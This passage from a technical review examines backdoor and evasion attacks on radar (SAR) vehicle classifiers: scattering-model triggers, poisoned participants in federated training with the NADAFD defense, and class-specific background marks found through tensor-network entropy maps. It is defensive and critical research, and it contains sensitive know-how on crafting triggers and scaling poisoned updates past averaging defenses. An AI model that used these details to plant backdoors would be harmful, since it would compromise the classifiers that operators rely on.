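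Over such a narrow band, the exponent α barely changes the image. Peng and colleagues took scatterers that fooled a network and tried each of the five possible values of α, and the rate at which they fooled the network stayed the same. Changing γ made no difference either, since even the largest value they allowed alters the echo by only about 5% at the edges of the radar's path. They see this as convenient for an attacker, who would not have to match an exact frequency response. But it also means that a simulated "trihedral" trigger looks almost the same as a simulated "sphere" trigger. A real trihedral corner reflects far more energy back to the radar than a sphere of the same size, and the formula includes that difference only if the user sets the amplitude A to match.

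### From seven numbers to a spot in a chip

Suppose a trihedral corner stands three meters beyond the middle of the scene and two meters to one side. Its parameters are x = 3, y = 2, α = 1 and L = 0, with γ small enough to ignore. Peng and colleagues took their radar settings from the MSTAR files: a center frequency of 9.6 GHz, a bandwidth of 0.59 GHz and a viewing angle that changes by 0.051 radians, or 2.9 degrees.

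The computer first evaluates the formula at 85 frequencies and 85 angles. This gives 7,225 complex numbers with nearly the same magnitude, so their phases encode the position of the corner. With the radar in the middle of its path, the phase makes 11.8 more full turns at the highest frequency than at the lowest. This difference gives the range, since it would be zero for a corner in the middle of the scene and 23.6 turns for one six meters beyond the middle. Similarly, the phase makes about 6.5 turns as the radar moves from one end of its path to the other, which gives the cross-range position.

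These samples lie on a fan-shaped grid, because each viewing angle contributes a line of frequencies pointing in a slightly different direction. The computer interpolates them onto a rectangular grid with the coordinates f_x = f cos φ and f_y = f sin φ. On the new grid the phase is

−(4π/c)(x f_x + y f_y)

so it turns at a constant rate in both directions. A Fourier transform converts a pattern of this kind into a single peak, whose position depends on the two rates.

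The computer adjusts the samples in two ways before the transform. It first multiplies them by a window, which fades them out toward the edges of the grid. This weakens the strong ripples that would otherwise surround the peak, but makes the peak a little wider. The computer then surrounds the samples with zeros until the grid measures 128 by 128, which produces smaller pixels without separating objects any better.

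The inverse Fourier transform gives a complex image whose magnitude is the picture of the corner. With these settings, a pixel covers about 17 centimeters in range and 20 centimeters in cross-range, so the peak appears 18 pixels beyond the middle of the chip and 10 pixels to the side. The radar can separate objects only if they are at least about 25 centimeters apart in range or 31 in cross-range, and the window increases these distances somewhat. The corner therefore appears as a blurred spot several pixels across, with faint ripples. A dihedral corner with the same amplitude would form a short line.

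Peng and colleagues insert the scatterer by adding its image to a chip with pixel values between 0 and 1 and capping any sum above 1 at 1. For an evasion attack, they compute different parameters for every chip. A backdoor could use the same parameters for every chip, or fix the scatterer's position relative to the vehicle, to give the network a consistent pattern.

Peng and colleagues argue that adding the scatterer's image to the vehicle's image is equivalent to adding their radar echoes, because the Fourier transform is linear. That holds for complex images, but the images they add contain only magnitudes. If a pixel on the vehicle has a magnitude of 0.6 and the scatterer contributes 0.3, their method always gives 0.9. With real echoes, the result could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the phases. The error is small where the scatterer falls on dark ground, but on the vehicle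 a real reflector could cancel some of the bright spots that the simulation makes brighter.

### Advantages over a patch of pixels

The main physical objection to the triggers of *CMo-IABA* is that they vary too sharply from pixel to pixel. The ASCM avoids this because every choice of its seven parameters produces a spot or line with the blur and ripples that the radar would give a real object of that kind. The search for a trigger is also much smaller, since an attacker adjusts seven numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

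The blur also helps the pattern survive ordinary image processing. A median filter, a common way to clean up noisy images, replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood. Peng and colleagues found that one simulated scatterer fooled networks 53.7% of the time without the filter and 40.1% with it. The success rate of an attack that altered a similar number of separately chosen pixels dropped from 65.6% to 0.2%. The filter removes a single bright pixel but leaves most of a spot several pixels wide. These are evasion results, but the same explanation should apply to triggers, so a scatterer trigger may be harder to remove with the blurring and noise that defenders add to training images.

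Such a trigger is less obviously stealthy. On average, almost all the energy of one of Peng's scatterers was spread over 50 pixels of an 88 by 88 chip, and the L2 distance between the chips with and without it was 2.87. Adding a white square of 3 by 3 pixels to a black background gives an L2 distance of 3, so by the measure that *CMo-IABA* minimizes, a scatterer is about as conspicuous as a small white square. Peng and colleagues were trying to fool the network rather than to hide the scatterer, and a weaker one would have a smaller L2 distance. But a scatterer is likely to go unnoticed mainly if it resembles the bright spots that any vehicle produces, and an analyst who knows the vehicle well could still question the extra corner.

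A defender can use the same model to look for a trigger, by fitting scattering centers to a suspicious chip and checking for one that doesn't belong to the vehicle. Finding the trigger by examining the network itself would be harder. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* reports that a network's internal features often mix the components of different scattering centers, which leads to errors when researchers try to separate them.

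### What "physically realizable" means

In SAR research, "physically realizable" often means only that a radar could have recorded the pattern, not that someone built the object, imaged it with a radar and found that the network responded as planned. Two evasion studies make this weaker claim. *A Physically Realizable Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Target Recognition Model* argues that no real radar system could produce the patterns in earlier attacks. Its method generates pictures of scatterers from a scattering model and searches for the best place in the background to put them. The Chinese-language *幅值调制引导的SAR图像对抗样本生成方法* (roughly, "A method for generating adversarial SAR images guided by amplitude modulation") also takes into account the range of signal strengths that a radar can record.

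In *SAR-AE-SFP*, Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) use the term "pseudo physics" for attacks that account for scattering but leave out the actual imaging process. They argue that such attacks are not feasible in the three-dimensional world. The description fits the scatterers of Peng and colleagues, who left real-world tests to future work.

Peng and colleagues start their search from positions on the vehicle or in its radar shadow, because these regions contain most of the information that a network uses. But a reflector on the ground in the shadow would receive almost no energy and send almost none back. The formula has no parameter for whether the radar beam reaches the object, so it can still place a bright spot there. A tall object could rise out of the shadow into the beam, but the radar measures distance, and the top of the object is closer to the radar than its base, so its echo would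 appear in a different place in the image. The formula cannot represent this shift either, because it contains x and y but no height.

The model also adds up the echoes of separate objects, so it omits waves that bounce from the vehicle to the reflector and then back to the radar. Such echoes are likely when a reflector is mounted on or right next to a metal vehicle. The long scatterers in Peng's simulations also benefit from facing the radar squarely, to within 1.5 degrees, which an attacker would have to arrange in practice. Because A is a brightness relative to the vehicle, not a radar cross-section in square meters, a successful simulation doesn't establish how large the object would have to be.

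An attacker may well add computed triggers to the poisoned training chips, since this requires no radar, and later place a real reflector in the scene. The backdoor then works only if the reflector's radar image is close enough to the computed trigger. An experiment that uses the same scattering model to compute the triggers for both training and testing cannot show whether this condition holds, however high its success rate.

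The backdoor might still work despite this difference. A network that learned the trigger from chips with many different backgrounds and vehicles might tolerate some variation in the trigger's shape and brightness. The attacker could make the network more tolerant by varying the parameters slightly in the training chips, but this would also make an ordinary bright object more likely to set off the backdoor.

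### Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned network

Some of a scatterer trigger's success may be unrelated to the poisoning, as with any trigger made of bright points. Peng and colleagues measured how often simulated scatterers cause errors in unpoisoned networks, using 1,000 MSTAR chips, 100 from each of ten classes. They chose only chips that all eight of their networks classified correctly, so that any error after adding a scatterer would be due to the scatterer. A single simulated scatterer caused errors on 53.7% of the chips on average, ranging from 39.5% for MobileNetV2, a compact network for photographs, to 67.3% for AlexNet, an older and larger one.

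A backdoor trigger would usually affect an unpoisoned network less than Peng and colleagues' scatterers did. The researchers optimized each scatterer for one chip and network, while a backdoor needs a pattern that works on many chips. They also counted every wrong answer, not just one chosen label. When they tested sets of three scatterers on a different network from the one used to optimize them, the average error rate fell from 87.2% to 25.7%, even though each set was still tailored to its chip.

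How often a network assigns the target label by accident depends on the label. In Peng's experiments, networks mostly mistook each class of vehicle for two to five other classes. Networks that misclassified the D7 bulldozer, for example, mostly took it for a ZIL131 truck, a ZSU234 air defense vehicle or a T62 tank. If an attacker chooses "ZIL131" as the target label, even an unpoisoned network may give that label to some bulldozers with a bright spot. If the target label rarely appears among the errors, nearly all of the attack's success would come from the poisoned training.

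The scatterer's type and brightness also affect the error rate. In a smaller test, long scatterers caused errors on 57.5% of the chips and small ones on 22.4%. The average error rate was 45.6% when the scatterer could be no brighter than the brightest point on the vehicle, and 69% when the limit was half a decibel higher. Peng and colleagues attribute this increase partly to how SAR software rescales an image so that its brightest pixel has the value 1. If that pixel belongs to the scatterer, the whole vehicle becomes darker. But half a decibel darkens it by only about 6%, so dimming alone seems unlikely to explain such a large increase.

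The accidental error rate varies so much that a researcher has to measure it with the trigger actually used rather than take it from another study. The measurement requires an unpoisoned network with the same design and training settings as the poisoned one, trained on unaltered copies of the same chips.

In a made-up example with 1,000 triggered chips from outside the target class, the two networks' answers might look like this:

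| | Unpoisoned network: target label | Unpoisoned network: another label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned network: target label | 240 | 660 | 900 |
| Poisoned network: another label | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The success rates are 90% with poisoning and 25% without. Without poisoning, the scatterer failed to produce the target label on 750 chips, and the poisoned network gave that label for 660 of them, or 88%. The backdoor is therefore effective, although a quarter of its apparent success required no access to the training data.

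The reason a chip receives the wrong label matters to the network's owner because the two causes call for different remedies. Checking the source of the training data could prevent poisoning, but it would not help with the 250 chips that are misclassified by a network trained on clean data. If the unpoisoned network also gave the target label 80% of the time, there would be little reason to call the result a backdoor, and an attacker would not need to tamper with the training.

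The control takes very little extra work, because most researchers already train an unpoisoned network to measure how much the backdoor reduces accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) has a typical design. It trains a clean network as a baseline, then retrains it with 5%, 10% or 20% poisoning, using a white square of 3 by 3 pixels as the trigger. To measure the attack success rate, it adds the square to test images from outside the target class. A study with this design already has the clean network and the triggered images, so the control would only require running that network on those images.

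Neither the title of Zeng, Chen and colleagues' article nor Hou and colleagues' citation of it shows whether the study included this control. The control matters more for ASCM triggers than for faint pixel noise, because the ASCM produces the sort of bright spots that Peng and colleagues used to fool unpoisoned networks.

A second comparison would test how specific the backdoor is. The researcher replaces the trigger with a scatterer of the same brightness but a different position or length, and runs the altered chips through both networks. If the poisoned network gives the target label for almost any added bright spot, it has learned a much cruder rule than the attacker intended. A fence post or a parked car could then set off the backdoor, and the owner might discover it during ordinary use. The researcher should also repeat the training several times, since two networks trained on the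 same data can react differently to an unfamiliar bright spot, and a single unpoisoned network may be unusually easy or hard to fool.

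## Poisoned participants in shared training

Federated learning lets several organizations train one SAR classifier together without showing each other their images. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method for data scattered over mobile devices, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In each round of training, the central server sends the current network to some of the participants, collects the changes they make to the weights and adds the average change to the network:

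θ_new = θ_old + Σ (n_i / n) · Δ_i

where θ stands for the network's weights, Δ_i is the change from participant i, n_i is the number of images that participant trained on, and n is the total for the round. Without access to the images, the server can't check them for false labels or odd bright spots.

Averaging gives some protection against a lone attacker. If five participants have equally many images, each change counts for a fifth, and the other four pull the network back toward ordinary behavior. According to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), such a backdoor quickly disappears from the shared network unless the attacker multiplies the change before sending it. With five participants, multiplying it by about five lets it survive the averaging at full strength. Averaging cannot prevent this, since Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine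 Learning* that a single participant who knows the others' changes can force a weighted average to any value. The attacker can instead send poisoned changes of ordinary size over many rounds, which *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) treats as the more realistic threat.

### The attack on ten participants

Hou and colleagues designed NADAFD, a defense for SAR classifiers, and tested it in a simulation with ten participants. They used MSTAR vehicle images and OpenSARShip, a collection of satellite radar images of ships. The server picked five participants at random in each of 200 rounds. The parameter α set how evenly the classes were spread among the participants, with smaller values making the spread less even. At α = 0.05, a participant may have many images of one vehicle and few of the others.

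Between one and five of the ten participants were malicious. They inserted the trigger into 10% to 50% of their own chips and changed the labels of those chips to a fixed target class. The trigger was a bright patch of 3 by 3 pixels, for which Hou and colleagues cite the scattering-model attack of Zeng, Chen and colleagues. The malicious participants poisoned only one round in the single-shot version of the attack and every round in the persistent version.

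A participant can influence only the rounds for which the server picks it, not every round. With three malicious participants out of ten, one round in twelve includes none of them and half of the rounds include at least two. With five, they form the majority of those picked in half of the rounds. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) review nineteen studies of attacks by several participants and argue that the strength of an attack depends on the malicious changes that reach the server. Most of those studies report only the number of malicious participants, as do Hou and colleagues.

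Hou and colleagues also don't state whether the attackers in the single-shot attack multiplied their changes or which round they poisoned. The round matters because a backdoor planted in round 20 would have 180 rounds to fade, while one planted in round 200 would have none.

### The spectrum of a small patch

Hou and colleagues describe the trigger as a bright scatterer embedded in the low frequencies of the image, where it should be hard to notice. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes of brightness across the chip, and high frequencies to sharp edges and fine grain. A patch three pixels wide contains both. Along one row it consists of three equal values, and its Fourier transform is

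H(f) = 1 + 2 cos(2πf)

where f is the frequency in cycles per pixel, from 0 to 0.5. H equals 3 at f = 0, still 2.4 at a quarter of the maximum frequency and 1 at half of it. It crosses zero at f = 1/3 and ends at −1. For the square patch, the transform is the product of H in the two directions. It does peak at zero frequency, but so does the transform of any pattern that only adds brightness.

The wavelet transform that Hou and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper gives a more concrete measure. With their three levels, its coarsest layer averages blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. If the patch lies entirely within one block, this layer holds 9/64 of the patch's energy, or 14%. The finer layers hold the other 86%, and more if the patch crosses a border between blocks.

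An attacker could make the trigger low-frequency by keeping only the coarse layer, but this would turn the small bright scatterer into a faint smear of 64 pixels, each with about a seventh of the original brightness. Hou and colleagues mention a frequency mask that guides the embedding, but they don't define it or give the patch's brightness or position, so the chips in their experiment may have contained a sharp patch, a smear or something in between.

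### Comparing the updates

NADAFD has three parts. For one of them, the server applies a Haar wavelet transform to each participant's change in the weights. It squares the results to get an energy E_i(p) at every position p, and measures how far the participants disagree there:

D(p) = max_i E_i(p) − min_i E_i(p)

The server flags positions where D is more than a chosen multiple of its average. If D were 0.3, 0.2, 3.1 and 0.4 at four positions, the average would be 1, and with a multiple of two the server would flag only the position with 3.1. A flag shows where there is a disagreement but not which participant caused it, and an honest participant with unusual data could cause one too.

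The server then reverses the wavelet transform to turn the flagged positions into a mask over the image. This step is hard to justify because the transform ran over network weights, so reversing it gives positions among the weights, which have no fixed relation to pixels in a chip. Hou and colleagues concede that the mask doesn't locate a trigger exactly, and interpret it as a sign of weaknesses that the participants' networks share. Yet they also credit this step with isolating the trigger's low-frequency energy. That would require low frequencies in the image to appear as low frequencies in the list of weights, and they offer no evidence of this.

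### Training with artificial speckle

For another part of NADAFD, the server generates extra training chips with the correct labels and sends them to the participants:

x_extra = x · (1 + N) + ξ · T · M

Here x is an ordinary chip, N is random grain drawn from a Gamma distribution (the usual statistical model of speckle), M is the mask, and ξ is the strength, set to 0.05. In training, the loss on the grainy chips counts half as much as the loss on ordinary ones. This is meant to train the network to recognize vehicles through heavy grain without mistaking grain for a trigger, or a trigger for a feature of the vehicle. Because Gamma values are positive, the formula as written can only brighten the ordinary chip, whereas real speckle also darkens pixels.

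T is the bigger problem, because Hou and colleagues define it as the trigger pattern and use the same symbol for the pattern the attackers insert. If the server adds the attackers' patch to correctly labeled chips, the network learns to ignore that patch, and a low attack success rate is unsurprising. An actual server wouldn't know the patch. The name of the wavelet step, "collaborative inversion", suggests that the server reconstructs the trigger from the updates, but the step produces only the mask. Perhaps T was a stand-in that differed from the real trigger, in which case the results would be more impressive. *DACO-BD* also depends on known triggers, but its search for augmentations explicitly requires them.

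### Weighting the participants

The remaining part reduces the influence of participants whose behavior is erratic. In round r, each of them gets a score

H_i = γ · ‖Δ_i(r) − Δ_i(r−1)‖₂ + δ · KL(r, r−1)

where the KL term measures how much the answers of the participant's network have shifted since the preceding round, and γ and δ set the balance between the two terms. The participant's weight in the average is proportional to exp(−H_i), and it drops to zero if the score reaches a threshold, set at the 95th percentile.

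A participant who poisons the same way every time is consistent and could get a good score. But in the one run that Hou and colleagues plot, the malicious participants stay clearly apart from the honest ones throughout, and the paper doesn't explore why. The threshold is also lenient. If the server calculates the percentile over the five participants in a round, it excludes only the one with the worst score. When three of the ten participants are malicious, half of the rounds contain two or three attackers, and those who aren't excluded stay in the average with reduced weight.

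Hou and colleagues add a proof that training converges. The bound on the final error contains the term (1 − κ)² · ‖δ_T‖², where δ_T is the distortion caused by the trigger and κ is the fraction of it that the wavelet mask suppresses. The term vanishes if κ is 1. However, the proof doesn't show that the defense works, because it doesn't establish how large κ is and it replaces the behavior-based weights with ordinary ones.

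### Results against other defenses

Hou and colleagues compared NADAFD with plain averaging and several other methods, including Krum and Median. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps only the change closest to its nearest neighbors and discards the rest. Its guarantee requires that the honest participants have similar data and that 2f + 2 < n, where f of the n participants are malicious. With five participants per round, that allows for one attacker. Median takes the middle value for each weight separately.

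FedID excludes changes that stand out from the others. In *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, an earlier paper by largely the same team, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) combined three measures of distance, because an attacker can easily make a change look normal by any one of them. In Lockdown (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), each participant trains only about a quarter of the weights, those that matter most for its own images. At the end, the server sets to zero any weight that too few participants chose, on the assumption that only the attackers need the weights that recognize the trigger.

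The table gives the attack success rates at α = 0.5.

| Method | MSTAR: single-shot | MSTAR: persistent | OpenSARShip: single-shot | OpenSARShip: persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.61% | 98.34% | 96.23% | 98.97% |
| Krum | 52.15% | 70.72% | 54.62% | 74.04% |
| Median | 46.46% | 65.07% | 49.28% | 68.25% |
| FedID | 18.78% | 29.91% | 20.61% | 32.39% |
| Lockdown | 16.22% | 26.48% | 18.04% | 29.09% |
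| NADAFD | 5.65% | 9.26% | 7.43% | 11.22% |

The ranking of these methods is the same in every column. NADAFD also held up best when the data were less evenly distributed. At α = 0.05, its attack success rate under persistent attack on MSTAR was 9.96%, against 77.44% for Krum. NADAFD did not reduce clean accuracy on MSTAR, which was 95.05% without an attack, compared with 94.97% for plain averaging. When 30% of the participants were malicious and attacked persistently, clean accuracy was 92.21% with NADAFD and 89.41% with plain averaging.

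Hou and colleagues didn't report how often an unpoisoned network gives the target label when the bright patch is present. Some of the remaining 9% may therefore not come from the poisoning, and NADAFD may work better than that figure suggests.

Hou and colleagues report much lower attack success, below 3% on both datasets, when they explain their choice of three wavelet levels. They state that this is for a persistent attack with α = 0.5, 30% malicious participants and 30% of those participants' chips poisoned. But the paper's tables list rates of about 9.3% for MSTAR and 11.2% for OpenSARShip under persistent attack at the same α. A separate series on MSTAR gives 8.9% when the attackers poison 30% of their chips and 10.2% when three of the ten participants are malicious. The only rate under 3% in any table is 2.8%, for a single malicious participant. The rates below 3% may come from a weaker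 attack than the one stated, and 9% and 11% are the safer figures.

### How fair the comparison is

Krum's results are strange. Huang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, with the same α of 0.5 and 4 malicious participants out of 40. It cut attack success from 86.4% to 11.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 43.4%. One would expect this from a rule that discards all but one participant's work when everyone has different data. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the same photographs with a fixed trigger in their standardized set of tests, *BackFed*, and measured attack success of 5.1% for Krum and 59.5% for Median.

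In Hou's experiments, Krum let through around 70% of the attacks and hardly affected clean accuracy. With three malicious participants and α = 0.5, its accuracy was 83.94%, slightly above the 83.54% of plain averaging. Krum seems to have behaved more like an average than like a rule that selects a single participant, though the results needn't match those on photographs, because radar chips are different and MSTAR is a much easier dataset. Dao and colleagues found that federated backdoor studies are hard to compare because they differ so much in the number of attackers, the timing and the spread of the data, and the contrast here fits that description.

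FSBA, another of the rival defenses, appears from its title to be an attack. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 article, *FSBA: Invisible backdoor attacks via frequency domain and singular value decomposition*, whose first author is a W. Chen. Chen (2024) had already presented an attack based on the same decomposition, in *Invisible Backdoor Attack Through Singular Value Decomposition*, and stressed that it evades existing defenses. Elsewhere in the paper, Hou and colleagues cite a different article for FSBA, which also appears from its title to be about an attack.

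Hou and colleagues may have run a real defense under the name FSBA and cited it wrongly, as they did with OpenSARShip, for which they cite an article about a dataset of urban areas. Or they may have built a defense from ideas in the attack. Either way, readers can't tell which method achieved the 42.56% reported for FSBA under persistent attack on MSTAR, and the number is best ignored. EH-AT, which scored 28.74%, comes from an article on recognizing types of radio signal, so Hou and colleagues also adapted it to SAR images themselves. The comparisons with FedID and Lockdown are more informative because both are defenses against backdoors in federated learning.

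### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each part contributes, Hou and colleagues removed them one by one. Under persistent attack at α = 0.5, the attack success rates were:

| Version | MSTAR | OpenSARShip |
|---|---|---|
| Complete NADAFD | 9.27% | 11.23% |
| Without the wavelet comparison | 25.27% | 33.21% |
| Without the speckle training | 16.37% | 22.18% |
| Without the weighting | 14.92% | 21.37% |

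The wavelet comparison seems to matter most, but removing it also removes the mask used in speckle training, so the test does not isolate the comparison's effect. Without both, the attack still succeeds only a quarter of the time on MSTAR, compared with 98% under plain averaging. Speckle training and weighting therefore account for most of the protection, and if the extra chips contained the attackers' own trigger, the training alone could explain much of it. Testing speckle training alone, with a T that differs from the real trigger, would have helped show how much it contributes.

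Removing the weighting raised attack success less than removing either of the other parts, on both datasets and for both kinds of attack, although Hou and colleagues call the weighting's effect on persistent attacks significant. With evenly spread data and no wavelet comparison, the single-shot attack on MSTAR succeeded slightly more often than the persistent one, 13.91% against 12.80%. It is hard to see why poisoning one round would work better than poisoning all of them. The paper doesn't give the spread over repeated runs, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little.

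### The speckle test

Hou and colleagues also tested the networks on chips with simulated speckle at four strengths, from mild to severe. NADAFD had the highest average accuracy across the four on both datasets, although they show this only in a bar chart without numbers. NADAFD had trained on speckle from the same family of distributions, at a strength within the tested range, so it would be expected to outperform methods without such training.

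These chips contained no trigger, so the test measures only whether the classifier still recognizes vehicles and ships in grainy images. It does not show whether speckle hides the trigger from the network or helps it get past the defense, even though Hou and colleagues motivate their whole design with the danger that speckle conceals triggers. Testing for that danger would require measuring the attack success rate at each strength of speckle, with and without NADAFD.

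### Attackers who know the defense

Hou and colleagues describe attackers who can change both the strength of the attack and the trigger from round to round. The attackers in their experiments keep the strength constant, use a fixed patch as the trigger, and do not adapt to NADAFD.

Huang and colleagues did run such a test on Lockdown. Against ordinary attackers at α = 0.5, the defense had held attack success to 3.4%. When the attackers refused to update their choice of weights as the method requires, the rate rose to 86.3%. A change of settings lowered it to 4.6%. Attackers who also knew which weights the server would keep again reached 86.3%. The team had no remedy for that case, though participants don't normally know which weights the server will keep.

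The obvious target for a similar test of NADAFD is the behavior score, because malicious participants control their own training and could aim for changes that look steady. They can also ignore the extra chips the server sends them, or study the chips to learn which pattern they are meant to suppress.

A different trigger might be a threat even if the attackers don't know the defense. Dao and colleagues tested an attack called IBA, which adjusts its trigger to the shared network. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 100% of the time against seven of eight methods of combining participants' changes, including Krum and Median. Its triggers worked on up to 60% of the images before the attackers poisoned anything, so filtering out malicious participants would not have stopped that part of the attack.

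## Marks planted in the background of training images

An organization that trains a classifier can inspect every training image but may still miss a faint mark among thousands of grainy images. Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, looked for signs of such marks in the trained model instead. They altered the backgrounds of MSTAR images so that each background indicated the vehicle's class, trained a tree tensor network on them, and checked whether a map of the pixels that most influenced the model's output revealed the alteration.

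### How a tree tensor network classifies a chip

Physicists developed tensor networks to describe systems of many quantum particles, whose complete description would be too large to store. The classifier uses the same mathematics but runs on an ordinary computer.

Scharf and colleagues shrank each chip to 32 by 32 pixels, which gives the network 1,024 inputs. The network converts each pixel's brightness x, between 0 and 1, into a pair of numbers:

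φ(x) = ( cos(πx/2), sin(πx/2) )

A black pixel becomes (1, 0) and a white one (0, 1). Multiplying one number from each pair gives a product, and there are 2^1024 ways to pick the numbers. An ideal classifier would give every product a weight for each class and add up the weighted products to score that class. It could respond to any combination of pixels, but the number of weights would have more than 300 digits.

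The tree replaces this enormous table of weights, W, with 1,023 small ones. Each small table merges two lists of numbers, a and b, into a new list z:

z_i = Σ_j Σ_k V_ijk · a_j · b_k

where V holds the trained weights. The bottom level merges the pixels in pairs, the next level merges the results in pairs, and after ten levels a single list of eight scores remains, one for each class. Longer lists allow the network to learn more complicated rules.

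### Measuring how much a pixel matters

Because the tree only multiplies and adds, a computer can calculate the link between any one pixel and the rest of the model exactly. It rewrites the weights as

W = α₁ · u₁ ⊗ v₁ + α₂ · u₂ ⊗ v₂

where u₁ and u₂ apply to the pixel, v₁ and v₂ apply to everything else (the other pixels and the class scores), and ⊗ multiplies every entry on its left by every entry on its right. With W scaled so that α₁² and α₂² add up to 1, the pixel's entropy is

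H = −α₁² ln α₁² − α₂² ln α₂²

If α₂ is zero, changing the pixel multiplies all eight scores by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. The entropy is also zero. If the squares are 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.06, and if they are equal, it reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69.

Some evidence suggests that a feature's entropy indicates how useful it is. Felser, Trenti and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum-inspired Machine Learning on high-energy physics data*, classified simulated particle collisions from 16 measurements each. They used entropy and the correlations between measurements to pick the best eight. A network trained on those eight lost about one percentage point of accuracy, while one trained on the other eight was right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing between the two classes. Borella, Coppi and colleagues (2024), in *Ultra-low latency quantum-inspired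 machine learning predictors implemented on FPGA*, kept the four highest-entropy features out of eight in a dataset of Titanic passengers and lost a few percentage points of accuracy.

High entropy is harder to interpret than zero entropy. The calculation compares a pixel with everything else, including the other pixels, so a pixel can have high entropy because the network links it to its neighbors, even if it has little influence on the class. The map is also useful only if entropy differs between pixels. In *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks* (2026), which applies a related network to brain scans, entropy was large for all the features and so did not distinguish between them. However, those features had already been selected for relevance, and most pixels in a SAR chip would not pass such a selection.

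### One pixel and a whole background

Scharf and colleagues used eight MSTAR classes and split the chips at random into 6,626 for training and 2,840 for testing. The network trained on unaltered chips classified 99.05% of the test chips correctly, which is an ordinary result. Six neural networks in Singh and Singh's *Exploring Deep Learning Methods for Classification of SAR Images* (2023), which also used eight MSTAR classes, scored between 95.8% and 99.9%. The standard ten-class test, used in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), is somewhat stricter than a random split because the training chips were taken at one depression angle (17°) and the test chips at another (15°).

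In the single-pixel experiment, Scharf and colleagues chose one background pixel and replaced its value in every chip with

(8 − y)/10 · X

where y is the number of the class, from 0 to 7, and X is random noise with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.0001. The pixel was therefore about 0.8 in every chip of class 0, about 0.7 in every chip of class 1, and so on down to 0.1. The noise changes these values by only about 1%, far too little for neighboring classes to overlap, so the pixel alone identifies the class. The labels stayed correct.

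In the whole-background experiment, the researchers left the center of each chip unchanged and multiplied every background pixel by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.02, which typically changes the pixel by 14%. They drew one pattern of factors for each class and applied it to every chip in that class. They call this pattern speckle, but real speckle differs from image to image.

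The background pixels together reveal the class, even though each one is only weak evidence of it. Suppose a background has 700 pixels, each varying naturally by 50% from chip to chip. Two classes' factors for the same pixel typically differ by 20%, or 0.4 standard deviations. If the pixels vary independently, the combined separation between the classes is √700 × 0.4, or more than ten standard deviations.

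| Training chips | Accuracy on altered test chips | Accuracy on clean test chips | Errors on 2,840 clean chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 99.05% | 27 |
| One background pixel altered | 99.3% | 92.68% | 208 |
| Whole background altered | 99.86% | 82.18% | 506 |

The entropy maps fit these results. For the network trained on unaltered chips, entropy was high in the middle, where the vehicle is, and low around it. Scharf and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network mostly ignored the background, even though MSTAR's unaltered backgrounds can reveal the class. In the single-pixel experiment, the altered pixel had by far the highest entropy in the chip. In the whole-background experiment, the map showed that the network relied heavily on the background.

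A simpler check might also have found the single pixel. Its value varied by only about 1% between chips of the same class, whereas speckle makes normal background pixels vary much more, so listing each pixel's variance within each class should expose it. Training a very simple model might also reveal the mark. Yu (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that marks of this kind are almost linearly separable, meaning a weighted sum of pixels for each class is nearly enough to tell them apart. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proves a similar result for some types of marked dataset and uses simple networks as detectors. On MSTAR, a simple model might do well even without marks, so its success could be weaker evidence of them. Scharf and colleagues did not compare the entropy map with either alternative.

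### Eight marks instead of one trigger

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes backdoors from availability poisoning, which makes a model worse on inputs in general. These experiments are closer to availability poisoning. Scharf and colleagues altered every chip rather than a small share, and gave each class its own mark instead of using one trigger for one target label. The resulting networks do noticeably worse on clean chips.

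Clean accuracy falls because the network relies on marks that clean chips don't have. In the single-pixel case, a clean chip can also carry the wrong mark by accident. For example, a background brightness of 0.3 at that pixel matches the mark of class 5.

A stealthy attacker would avoid such a loss in accuracy because the network's owner could detect it. Testing on 200 trustworthy chips, the owner would expect about two errors from a clean network but find about 15 with the single-pixel network. Other people want the loss, to protect a dataset from anyone who would train on it without permission. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes the altered images used for this purpose, called "unlearnable examples".

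NIST notes that owners can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring accuracy, but this works only if they have clean chips from another source. Someone who downloaded the altered MSTAR chips and split them at random would measure an accuracy of 99.3% or 99.86%. Both are higher than the accuracy with unaltered chips, so that person would have no reason to suspect a problem and would benefit most from inspecting the model's internals.

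The marks could probably also work as triggers. In *Are You Tampering With My Data?* (2018), Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues changed one pixel in every training image of one class, such as airplanes, and then made the same change to test images of another class. Four of their six networks misclassified between 74.1% and 98.9% of those images. In *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues gave each class its own pixel and then shuffled the marks among the images. Their network classified images by the mark rather than the picture 72% of the time.

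Scharf and colleagues tested chips with the correct mark and chips with no mark, but not chips with another class's mark. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) compares results on matching and mismatched marks to test whether a model depends on them. A model that depends on them completely should classify every image correctly with matching marks and every image incorrectly with mismatched ones. Testing the MSTAR chips with mismatched marks would also have given an attack success rate for each of the eight marks.

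### A rare trigger on the vehicle

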